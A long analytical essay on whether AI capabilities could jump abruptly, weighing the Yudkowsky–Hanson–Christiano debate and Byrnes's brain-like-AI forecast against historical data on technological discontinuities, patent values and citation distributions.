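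Whether intelligence has such a threshold depends on how useful an incomplete mind is. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's list of abilities that AI still needed: understanding language as humans do, accumulating knowledge, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. Christiano would expect a system to be fairly capable if it was good at three of these and poor at the fourth, while Yudkowsky's colleagues would expect it to be much less capable. Language models became very useful while they were good at language but still poor at learning from experience after training, which favours Christiano's view.

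### One algorithm

Large advances could also come if intelligence rests on one fairly simple algorithm. Finding it might take only one or a few discoveries, and each could bring a huge gain. AI Impacts gives several reasons why people suspect this. Evolution found human intelligence relatively quickly, and some people think the mental moves needed for Go are nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Existing deep learning methods may even be that algorithm, needing only adjustment and more hardware. In that case, the big discovery has already been made, and the remaining progress could be continuous.

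AI Impacts finds the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, and large discontinuities are rare. It would change its mind if there were a strong reason to think intelligence is simpler than all of those inventions, and if very simple innovations turned out to cause discontinuities often. But this reply only addresses jumps. One simple algorithm could account for most of the progress in AI even if performance rose smoothly as developers gave the algorithm more compute.

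Yudkowsky's view moved in this direction. In 2017, replying to a critic quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he said that recursive self-improvement was only one part of a broader question about how quickly AI can gain abilities. Programs had recently become much better at Go without improving themselves in the way he had imagined. He later said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity a general system needed and how quickly it improved with more compute. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own had been. But he had believed fast gains required self-improvement, and scaling had produced them without it. He now found it more plausible that AI could stay at interesting levels below superintelligence for a while before any foom.

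This was a large concession. In 2008 Yudkowsky had described a scenario in which programmers with only partial insight push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he thought this unlikely and said it would count somewhat against his view. Developers have since improved language models in much the same way. He was right that a simple design could achieve a lot, but scaling that design has taken enormous amounts of hardware, which makes it hard for a small team to surprise everyone.

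### Byrnes's brain-like method

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a small team could still make a large advance on its own, because he expects a different kind of AI to replace language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. His evidence is the human brain. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a rather small genome, yet that same design allowed humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

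Byrnes guesses that once researchers understand this algorithm, they could train a human-level AI from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card. He thinks it would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from a method that seems irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than humans at working things out in nearly every field. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, puts the equivalent effort at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects this stage to last at most two years, and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might be enough. Self-improvement could shorten the stage but would not be required.

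Byrnes expects the change to be sudden because the new method would not learn by imitation. Language models become useful early by copying human text, but he thinks existing human knowledge then limits them. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human then takes little more. The new method will also struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. He therefore answers Christiano's argument from competition by saying that the field may not become crowded until it is too late for competition to make progress gradual.

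A follower of Christiano could reply that advantages such as speed, size and easy copying should help weaker versions of the method first, by making up for what they lack. Byrnes answers that the rise would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the method do impressive things but kept it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he cannot think of one. His challenge is reasonable, but nobody has built the method, and unexpected bottlenecks often appear only when people try to make something work.

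The forecast therefore rests on several assumptions:

- Language models will not reach superintelligence first.
- The core of intelligence is simple enough for a small group to find, although decades of research have not found it.
- The method needs little compute and does not depend on large collections of training data.
- Hardly any research separates the first impressive results from superintelligence.

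Byrnes does not argue for the first assumption in the essay. Byrnes (2026) explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the third would make research unusually fast, because researchers could test each idea quickly and cheaply. He also sees the history of language models as modest support for his view, though he considers such analogies weak evidence. But cheap training would make a lead harder to keep. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known, so the first group would need to keep the method secret or act before the others caught up.

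In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that language models will help researchers look for the new method only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. If the models instead do much of the searching themselves, the companies with the most AI systems and compute may well find the method before a small outside group does.

Byrnes concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase shows that people can overlook a simple and useful idea for a long time, but far fewer people were trying to improve luggage than are now trying to improve AI.

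## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

One discovery rarely puts a small group far ahead of the world, and researchers have tried to work out how rarely. The largest attempt is AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuities, which collected historical data on many things, including building heights, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives.

Researchers at AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, many came from questions on Facebook and Quora, and some from searching Google Images for graphs showing abrupt change. The group also offered rewards for strong examples, ranging from $50 to $500 according to the magazine Discover. For each case they pursued, the researchers looked for measures with usable data, such as the pounds of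 cotton one worker could clean in a day. At each new record, they decided whether earlier progress looked linear or exponential, calculated how many years the advance would have taken at the old rate, and subtracted the years that had actually passed. They counted a difference of ten years or more as a discontinuity, and a hundred or more as a large one. Finally, a researcher judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it, which AI Impacts calls a robust discontinuity.

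The finished investigation has 21 case studies and 38 trends. The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years ahead of trend, 39 of which were at least a century ahead. Only 20 of the 88 were robust, and only 14 of those were at least a century ahead. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, since one event can affect several measures.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
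| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | more than 100 |
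| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The nuclear case shows how the calculation works. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives round figures for the power of explosives relative to the same weight of TNT. It rose from 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500, which is 2,250 times the old record, or 11.1 doublings. At the old rate, that would have taken more than 5,500 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and arrives at about 7,000 years.

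Many famous inventions produced much smaller jumps, or no detectable jump. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, and penicillin caused no jump in any measure of syphilis that AI Impacts could check. Grace explains that penicillin was not much more effective than the drug it replaced but far less unpleasant to take.

The most useful result on lumpiness is that large robust jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in an average trend, or 38% in the trends that had at least one. The other 86% includes small steps, but also the 74 jumps that were smaller or less clear and any big advance that fell short of ten years of progress.

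The method can also miss lumpy progress altogether. If a technology improved tenfold once a century and stood still in between, its progress would be extremely lumpy. But once the pattern was established, each step would bring exactly the hundred years of progress that the average rate predicts. After subtracting the hundred years that had passed, the researchers would be left with zero and record no discontinuity.

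### From picked cases to a base rate

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its results can't show how common jumps are in general. About a third of the trends it studied had a large, robust jump. AI Impacts treats this share as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, although it may have missed some jumps because it studied some trends only for short periods. Grace thought jumps were more common than she had previously believed, because the team found many where it wasn't looking for them. She expected further checking to change many details, but not to add or remove more than three of the ten events.

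A later base-rate estimate avoided this kind of selection by starting from 50 technologies in Wikipedia's history of technology. Its author read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities seemed big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies. The author guessed that about a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in 50, or 8%, which the author rounded up to roughly 10%.

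Eight of the 50 technologies offer a small check on that guess, because AI Impacts had already studied them. The author had listed seven of the eight as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts had found large robust jumps in three of those. If the same share of all the author's listed jumps are large and robust, about five of the 50 technologies had one, which is also 10%. Seven cases are very few, and the author's quick judgments could be wrong in either direction.

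Excluding printing, technologies that had a big jump had it an average of 88 years after 1750, or after the technology began if that was later. This suggests that the chance of a big jump is about 1% a year for a technology that will have one at some point, and 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random. The trends AI Impacts studied also averaged about 0.1% a year, but the agreement may be partly luck. AI Impacts chose its trends for being jumpy, which raises the figure, and followed some of them through thousands of years without jumps, which lowers it.

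Applying such a rate to AI requires choosing a period, because a jump around the time AI reaches human ability matters much more than a jump at some other point in its history. The general figures give about a 1% chance of a large robust jump in a given decade. For AI, the 50-technology estimate raises the figures to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and a 2% chance per year if it does. These higher figures are based more on intuition than on any fixed method, and they put the chance for a given decade between 5% and 6%.

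But these chances are for a single measure, and many measures of AI could matter, including skill at programming, persuasion, research and planning. If 20 measures mattered and each had an independent 0.1% chance of jumping in a given year, the chance of at least one jump that year would be about 2%. The base rate is therefore a much stronger reason to be initially doubtful of any particular predicted jump than to expect no jumps anywhere.

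Some critics think this exercise is misguided because a historian with enough archival work and hindsight can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly, even when the change surprised almost everyone. European ships grew larger over centuries, for example, but people in Tokugawa Japan did not experience that growth as gradual. This is a fair warning that a smooth trend can still surprise people and shift power. It is a weaker objection to AI Impacts' account of how technologies improve, because the researchers set a rule for counting jumps and found dozens of them.

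### What the jumps have in common

Four of the ten events involve speed across the Atlantic: the two telegraphs, the aeroplane and the missile. Grace traces the aeroplane's jump to a threshold in range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903. Ocean liners reached that average speed in 1909, so the aeroplane would have been only six years ahead of trend if it could have crossed the ocean. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. By the time aeroplanes could fly that far, in 1919, sixteen years of gradual improvement had made them much faster, and the first non-stop crossing averaged about four times the speed of the best liner.

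A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. The first one to do so was therefore certain to be hundreds of years ahead of the trend set by aeroplanes. Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

Thresholds of this kind probably apply to AI. Suppose a company will let an AI system do a job unsupervised only when it fails at fewer than one task in a thousand. If the system starts out failing at nearly every task and its failure rate halves every year, it needs about ten years to reach that threshold. Until then it does none of the job unsupervised, and then it can do all of it. Different jobs have different thresholds, so the effect on the whole economy would be smoother than the effect on any one job. As with the missile, people who track the failure rate would see the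 change coming.

Two of the jumps came from new physical principles. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei, which store vastly more of it than chemical bonds do. AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power more to this gap than to the chain reaction, which Yudkowsky compared with AI. The superconductor also surprised physicists, who had understood their best theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature, and the next year a related one did so above 90 kelvin. But discoveries in basic science rarely have such effects. By Grace's rough count, the twentieth century had about 70 discoveries of comparable importance, few of which immediately gave people a new ability. Nobody knows of a gap in AI like the one between chemical and nuclear energy, though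 the undiscovered learning method that Byrnes expects would create one if it exists.

The effect of sudden spending is harder to separate from that of physics. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* considers whether the money came because people could already see a large jump ahead, since spending a little each year is pointless on a project that only works at enormous cost. In that case, the expected jump partly caused the spending.

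A surge in AI spending would have to be enormous to count as a jump ahead of trend. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a project that used ten times as much compute as the trend predicted would be only about 1.7 years ahead. Getting ten years ahead would take more than a million times as much compute as predicted, which no company or government could buy.

Measuring jumps in years can therefore be misleading. Before 1945, explosives improved so slowly that a new one only 15% more powerful than the record would have been a century ahead of trend. In AI, an innovation with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 would be little more than three years ahead of the trend in compute. AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity, but it could give its owner an enormous advantage. If AI never has a hundred-year jump, the main reason will be that it was already improving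 so quickly.

Jumps were also common in measures that few people were trying to maximise. AI Impacts tracked 16 product features that were useful but not the main goal, such as the size of a ship, and found an average of 4.6 jumps in each, compared with 0.7 in the other 22 trends. Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired higher than any earlier weapon, but it was inaccurate and carried a very small payload. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any previous ship, but its holds were never full and it lost money for years. These jumps seem to have happened because someone was willing to sacrifice other qualities for one they wanted more than anyone else did.

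Developers work hard to improve performance on the main measures of AI, which makes this sort of jump less likely there. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the two AI trends it studied, computer chess and image recognition, although two trends are very little evidence. An ability that nobody trains for or tests could still improve abruptly without anyone noticing at first.

Jumps tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors went from rising 0.41 kelvin a year to rising 5.7. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the best explosive weapon went from 4,500 times the power of TNT in 1945 to 5 million times by 1960. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking.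 If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

### Small improvements inside an industry

Records show who was best at each date, but not how much of the gain came from improving an invention after its first use. To measure that, economists have used accounts of particular industries. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, studied cracking, which splits the heavy molecules in crude oil into lighter ones suitable for gasoline. He divided progress into a first phase, from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a second, covering all the improvements engineers made to the process afterwards. He then compared how much labour, fuel, raw material and capital each process needed to make enough gasoline for a given amount of transport.

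| Process | Hours of labour in the first commercial plant | Hours of labour after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | 56.0 (1913) | 9.1 (1922) |
| Tube and Tank | 12.3 (1922) | 4.4 (1938) |
| Houdry | 4.7 (1938) | not available |
| Fluid | 0.8 (1942) | 0.4 (1955) |

Labour fell by a factor of 140 between 1913 and 1955. On a log scale, the improvements in the last column account for at least 72% of that fall. The first Tube and Tank plant needed more labour than an improved Burton plant, and the first Houdry plant needed slightly more than an improved Tube and Tank plant, though new processes had other advantages, such as better gasoline in Houdry's case. The third switch in the table, to the fluid process, did save labour from the start. The fluid process needed about a sixth as much labour as the first Houdry plant had four years earlier. Enos concluded that improvement mattered as much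 as invention, and that it seemed to bring greater savings than replacing one process with another.

But his improvements include building larger plants, borrowing advances from other industries and getting better at running the equipment, as well as small inventions. They also depended on the original inventions, because engineers could not refine the fluid process until somebody had thought of it. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that the fluid process was no more profitable than its rivals when it appeared in 1942, and that a stream of improvements over the next fifty years realised its potential, though none matched the original idea for genius. These accounts don't settle whether to credit the gains to the idea or to the improvements, but they do show that the first owner of a big idea may initially have little advantage. Rivals may also find another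 route, as the companies behind the fluid process did when they developed it in about six years to get around Houdry's patents.

Hollander's *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965) estimates how much of the rise in efficiency at several DuPont plants came from economies of scale and how much from different kinds of technical change. The plants made rayon, a textile fibre, and the chemical company gave Hollander thirty years of their detailed cost data and let him interview its staff. He found that technical change accounted for a very high proportion of the rise. Such a study is useful because cost records can capture modest changes to equipment and procedures that people would not suggest to AI Impacts as historic breakthroughs.

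Hanson's locomotive example supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence, because he was recalling a graph of speed or energy efficiency from memory when he gave it to AI Impacts, and he did not name the data behind it. Oil refining and rayon are better evidence, but both are mature manufacturing industries in which engineers can keep adjusting a plant for years. Developers replace an AI model much sooner, so more of the improvement has to happen between models.

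### When a jump brings power

Nuclear weapons, the largest jump in the table, did not bring an equally large jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts compared the cost of explosives in 2014 dollars. In 1920, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, and enough ammonium nitrate to match it cost about $5,600. In 1946, an additional atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole Manhattan Project is spread over the bombs made by then. The comparison is rough because the conventional prices exclude the rest of the bomb, but it doesn't suggest that the first nuclear weapons were cheaper for the same explosive power.

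In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 nuclear weapons, they were about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths. He thinks a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have given a country a decisive strategic advantage, but a two-year lead probably would not have.

The American nuclear monopoly came close to being a test of this. It lasted just over four years, from the first US explosion in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Critics of Christiano's estimate point out that the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and that slow bombers would have had to carry them past increasingly fast jet fighters. On this view, the monopoly ended before it could become decisive. Others reply that the United States did have a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. They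 also object to cost per ton as a measure of military power, since one aeroplane could now do what had taken a whole bombing campaign.

The dispute about 1949 may never be settled, but the reason for the delay is fairly clear. Even with a working design, producing enough uranium and plutonium took huge factories and years of work. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a trained model almost immediately and run as many copies as its computers allow, and the largest developers already own a great many computers. The Soviet Union had the years between the first bomb and a useful arsenal to catch up, and a rival in AI might have far less time.

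## How unequally value is spread across inventions and papers

Historical records capture only the inventions that set them, so they provide little evidence about the many that didn't. Hanson relies on wider research, a vast literature that he says clearly finds most of the value of innovation in many small innovations. His statement conflates two claims, that most innovations are small and that the small ones together are worth more than the large ones. Suppose a country produces 100 inventions in a year, 99 worth $1 million each and one worth $900 million. Then 99% of its inventions are small, but the large one supplies about 90% of the value.

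Almost everyone agrees that most innovations are small. It is an empirical question whether the small ones add up to most of the value, and most of the data come from patents.

### What inventions earn

Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, compiled eight datasets on the rewards from innovation. Two cover inventions whose owners applied for a German patent in 1977 and paid renewal fees totaling DM 16,075 until the patent expired in 1995. The value of each invention came from surveys and interviews. The other datasets record university royalties, gains on startups and profits from new drugs.

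| Data | Number of cases | Share of the value held by the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% |
| German patents, US inventions | 222 | 81–85% |
| Harvard licences, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% |
| Licences from six US universities, 1991–1994 | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% |
| Startups, two sets of venture capital investments | 383 and 670 | 62% and 59% |
| Technology companies after selling shares to the public | 110 | 62% |
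| New drugs of the 1970s | 98 | 55% |
| New drugs of 1980–1984 | 66 | 48% |

The German figures probably understate the inequality among all patents because they leave out patents whose owners stopped paying renewal fees early. Including those low-value patents would add little to the total value, but the top tenth would then contain more of the high-value patents and so hold a larger share.

Other methods give lower but still high shares. *Apportioning value in patent portfolio license and sale agreements* reports 1986 estimates by the economist Ariel Pakes, based on whether owners kept renewing their patents. The top tenth of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the United Kingdom and 47% in Germany. The bottom half held 2%, 3% and 7% respectively.

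*Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2017) instead estimated the value of 1.8 million US patents from how the owner's share price moved in the three days starting with the grant. The average patent was worth $10.4 million in 1982 dollars, the median $3.2 million, and one in a hundred was worth more than $121 million. The reported percentiles imply that the bottom half held at most 9% of the value and the top tenth between 37% and 77%. These estimates are noisy. News about the patent explained only about 1.5% of the variance in share prices during those three days, and when a firm received several patents on one day, the value was split equally among them, which hides differences. Much of the spread also comes from the size of the firms rather than from the patents.

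On this point the studies of patent value contradict Hanson's summary of the literature. Most inventions are small, but a minority earn most of the money. His summary may still be right about improvements that nobody patents, like those economists traced inside oil refineries and rayon plants.

His argument about AI can also hold despite the correction, because a top tenth may contain many inventions. The top tenth of the 772 German inventions contains 77, and the top hundredth of the patents that Kogan and colleagues valued contains 18,000. His argument depends on whether a single discovery can outweigh the rest, and we can't tell that from the top tenth's share of the total value.

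### How heavy the tail is

The answer depends on how value is distributed among the most valuable inventions. Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, measured this with a tail index, *a*. At the high end, doubling the value divides the number of inventions worth at least that much by 2ᵃ. They estimated *a* at about 0.6 to 1, using Harvard's licence revenues and owners' valuations of Dutch and British patents.

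When the index *a* is below 1, higher value bands are worth more in total than lower ones. If *a* is 0.8, doubling the value makes inventions only 1.74 times rarer, so inventions worth $2–4 million are together worth about 15% more than those worth $1–2 million, and each higher band is worth more again. The mean does not converge as the sample grows. The total is on average 1/(1 − *a*) times the largest single value, or five times when *a* is 0.8, so the largest invention typically supplies roughly a fifth of the total, however many inventions there are. With an index of 4, each band would be worth only an eighth as much as the band below, and the largest invention's share would shrink towards zero as the sample grew.

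Such a tail cannot go on forever, since no invention is worth more than the world economy, and it may not be the best fit to the data. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, tested several curves on the most valuable German patents and found that a lognormal distribution fitted best. (A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve.) A lognormal distribution has a finite mean, and the largest invention's share of the total eventually shrinks as the sample grows, but if the distribution is wide enough, this takes an enormous sample. The two distributions are hard to tell apart with only a few hundred patents, one of which its owner valued at a billion marks or more. Any argument that depends on the largest innovations being small therefore depends on the part of the distribution that researchers know least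 about.

### Large rewards without large advances

An invention's earnings are also an imperfect guide to how much it advances technology. A patent on a minor improvement can be very profitable if it keeps competitors out of a market. Rewards can also become unequal long after the inventor has finished work. Scherer and colleagues calculated what $1,000 invested in each of 110 young technology companies in the 1980s would have been worth at the end of 1995. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, made up 39% of the total. The companies' share prices had roughly followed a random walk, and the inequality grew over time. Many small percentage changes, multiplied together, produce a lognormal distribution without any single large event.

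Luck during development does not seem to fully explain why profits are so unequal, though. Earlier research on 16 companies found that 57% of projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those made an adequate return. When Scherer and colleagues simulated projects with odds like these and equal potential profits, the top tenth earned only 24% of the profits. Their more detailed simulations suggested that potential profits are themselves very unequal.

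How unequal the values look also depends on what is counted. The drug data are the least unequal in the table. Scherer and colleagues suggest that one reason is that several patents often protect one drug, and another is possible biases in how the profits were estimated. Value would probably look more evenly spread across whole AI models than across the separate ideas in them.

In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) tried to measure technical importance from the text of more than nine million US patents granted between 1840 and 2010. They count a patent as important if its wording differs from that of patents in the previous five years and resembles that of patents in the next ten. They call the top 10% breakthroughs. The average patent on a list of about 250 famous ones ranked above 74% of all patents by this measure, compared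 with 54% by citations. But the patents for pasteurisation and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth by the text measure.

Breakthroughs came in three waves, in the 1870s, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 on. When the number of breakthroughs per person was one standard deviation higher, annual productivity growth over the next ten years was 0.5% to 2% higher. This is some evidence that important patents matter to the whole economy as well as to their owners. It doesn't show how much of the growth came from the top tenth of patents, because Kelly and colleagues chose that cutoff in advance and did not estimate what the other 90% contributed. Their definition also counts hundreds of thousands of patents as breakthroughs, while Yudkowsky has in mind rare, decisive insights.

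Importance in this sense was only weakly related to a patent's market value. Among patents granted to the same firm in the same year and field, a patent at the 90th percentile of importance had an estimated market value less than half a percent higher than one at the median.

### A common curve for citations

Academic papers have no price, but researchers can count how often later papers cite them. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compares these counts across 14 fields. Among articles published in 1999, one with 100 citations was about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. But when the researchers divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for all 14 fields nearly coincided. An aerospace article with 20 citations, 3.5 times its field's average, was rarer within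 its field than a developmental biology article with 100, 2.6 times the average there.

The common curve is close to a lognormal with σ² = 1.3, or σ of about 1.14, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. σ² was also 1.3 for mathematics and for cybernetics, the only branch of computer science in the sample.

A lognormal makes it easy to calculate how much the top papers hold. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations above the mean that cuts off the top fraction *p* of a bell curve, which is 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. Let Φ(*x*) be the fraction of the bell curve below *x*. Counting each paper once for every citation it has moves the bell curve of logarithms up by σ standard deviations and leaves its width unchanged. The share of citations above the cutoff is therefore

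Φ(σ − *z*).

For σ = 1.14, the top 10% hold Φ(−0.14), or 44%.

| σ | Where it applies | Top 10% hold | Top 1% hold | Bottom half holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Citations in microbiology | 39% | 9% | 16% |
| 1.14 | Citations in all 14 fields | 44% | 12% | 13% |
| 1.34 | Citations in anaesthesiology | 52% | 16% | 9% |
| 2.00 | Invented for comparison | 76% | 37% | 2% |
| 2.46 | Chosen to match the German patents | 88% | 55% | 0.7% |

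If citations measured value perfectly, the top tenth of papers would hold a little less than half of the total value, and Hanson's summary would be roughly right for science. His summary would be badly wrong if value were spread as unequally as it is across patents.

The difference matters for leads. In the earlier two-team example, every discovery was the same size. If sizes vary, the variance of the gap between the teams grows. For lognormal sizes, 100 discoveries produce as much relative variance as 100/e^(σ²) equal ones, which is about 27 when σ is 1.14 but only about two when σ is 2. A typical gap would be smaller than this suggests, because much of the variance comes from rare, enormous discoveries. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, similarly warn investors that even a large number of projects leaves them with substantial risk.

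Later work supports the common curve as an approximation. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (2014) found that in a typical journal the top 29% of papers received about 71% of the citations, close to the 72% given by the lognormal with σ = 1.14.

But the fields are less alike than the word "universality" suggests. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) repeated the test on 184 fields and about 750,000 articles. Across all fields combined, 10% of articles scored above 2.36 times their field's average. If every field followed the same curve, about 10% of the articles in each would pass that threshold. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in research on paper and wood. It fell outside 9% to 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Much the same fields stood out five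 years earlier, so the differences were mostly not random.

Much of the disagreement comes from articles that nobody cites, which Radicchi and colleagues left out. When Waltman and colleagues left them out too, they found only 23 unusual fields, against 14 expected by chance. Leaving out uncited articles also lowers the share of citations credited to the top articles. In petroleum engineering, about two-thirds of articles had no citations after ten years. If the cited third followed the common curve, the top tenth of all the field's articles would hold about 73% of its citations instead of 44%.

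### Testing machine learning

Hanson proposed using the common curve to test whether AI is special. He reasoned that if progress in machine learning is much lumpier than progress elsewhere, its citations should be more unequal too, and that even a change in only the last five years should show up. He expected to find nothing unusual. He said that such citation data could change his mind, but that one impressive AI result should not, just as one big earthquake should not change a geologist's estimate of how large earthquakes usually are.

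No published study seems to have run the test as Hanson proposed it. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which compares papers that use AI with other papers in the same scientific disciplines. Citations were spread more unequally among the AI papers in every discipline examined. The top 20% of AI papers received about 80% of the citations and the top half about 95%, as in a lognormal with σ of about 1.66. This is weak evidence against Hanson's expectation, because a biologist who applies a neural network to cell images isn't doing machine learning research, and this σ can't be compared with 1.14 if the two studies treated uncited papers or differences between years differently.

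A 2025 analysis by the journal *Nature*, reported by the journalist Victoria Bela, found that the most-cited paper of the century so far came from four researchers at Microsoft. It introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers. According to the University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars*, the transformer paper ranked seventh, the AlexNet paper eighth and a 2015 review of deep learning sixteenth.

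These rankings are weaker evidence that AI is lumpy than they seem, because a very large field will produce record-breaking papers even if its citations are no more unequal than any other field's. On the common curve, the most-cited of 1,000 papers typically gets about 20 times the average, and the most-cited of a million gets about 130 times. AI also has readers in many other fields. The University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of both the AlexNet paper and the review, made this point. Kaiming He, a co-author of the residual network paper, told Scientific American that such figures reflect how popular machine learning has become.

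A proper test would compare machine learning papers with papers of the same age in fields of similar size, once those papers have had years to collect citations. Waltman and colleagues found much larger differences between fields when they counted citations for only three years instead of ten, so machine learning papers from the last few years might look unusual only because they are recent.

### What a citation count measures

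Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because authors cite what they use, and a useful tool need not be a large advance. EMBL's *The usefulness of tools* notes that the paper on DESeq2, a program for analysing gene activity, ranks eighteenth by citations among this century's papers. The deep learning review, which introduced no new method, ranks higher.

A patent's citation count can be a poor guide to its value. Kelly and colleagues mention a patent for a method of swinging on a swing, granted to a five-year-old boy, which had 11 citations by 2018, one more than Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent. The comparison is unfair to Bell because patents did not record citations consistently until 1947, but some of the swing patent's citations came from patents on DNA-binding proteins. Kogan and colleagues describe an IBM patent for reserving a place in an aeroplane's toilet queue,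 which IBM let lapse even though it was among the most-cited fifth of patents from its year.

Citations also attract more citations. *The Matthew effect in empirical data* reviews evidence that success in science breeds further success, and notes that even papers that attract criticism have a high impact. If authors everywhere tend to cite what others have already cited, the common curve may reflect their habits and have little to do with the size of discoveries. Those habits can also change as a field grows. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist's essay, describes a study of 90 million papers by Chu and Evans, who found that new papers have more trouble becoming influential in fields with a lot of research. Machine learning is such a field, so a few established papers might dominate its citations even if progress were smooth.

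Hanson himself raised a different problem, which is that a paper's citations may depend on its rank within its field and not on the size of its advance. The best discovery might be twice as valuable as the next in one field and 1,000 times as valuable in another, but if everybody cites the best paper in each field simply because it ranks first, both fields will show the same citation curve. Hanson thought this would be surprising, and wanted clear evidence that fields differ in lumpiness before he took the idea seriously.

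Silverberg and Verspagen's results suggest that a milder version of the problem is likely. They found a tail index of 3 to 5 for patent citations and 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, so citations are spread far more evenly than money. If citations rise as a power of value, turning a value index of 0.8 into a citation index of 4 requires a power of 0.8/4, or 0.2, which means a patent needs 32 times the value to get twice the citations. This figure is only illustrative, because the two indices come from different sets of patents. But if papers behave at all similarly, a field with a few huge advances could have a citation curve that looks almost ordinary, and Hanson's test would miss them.

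Readers of Hanson's proposal also objected that companies keep important work secret. He answered that people who call recent progress lumpy usually point to published results, so it is fair to test their claim on published results. That answer was reasonable when the leading laboratories published most of their methods, but it is less convincing now that they keep many of them private.

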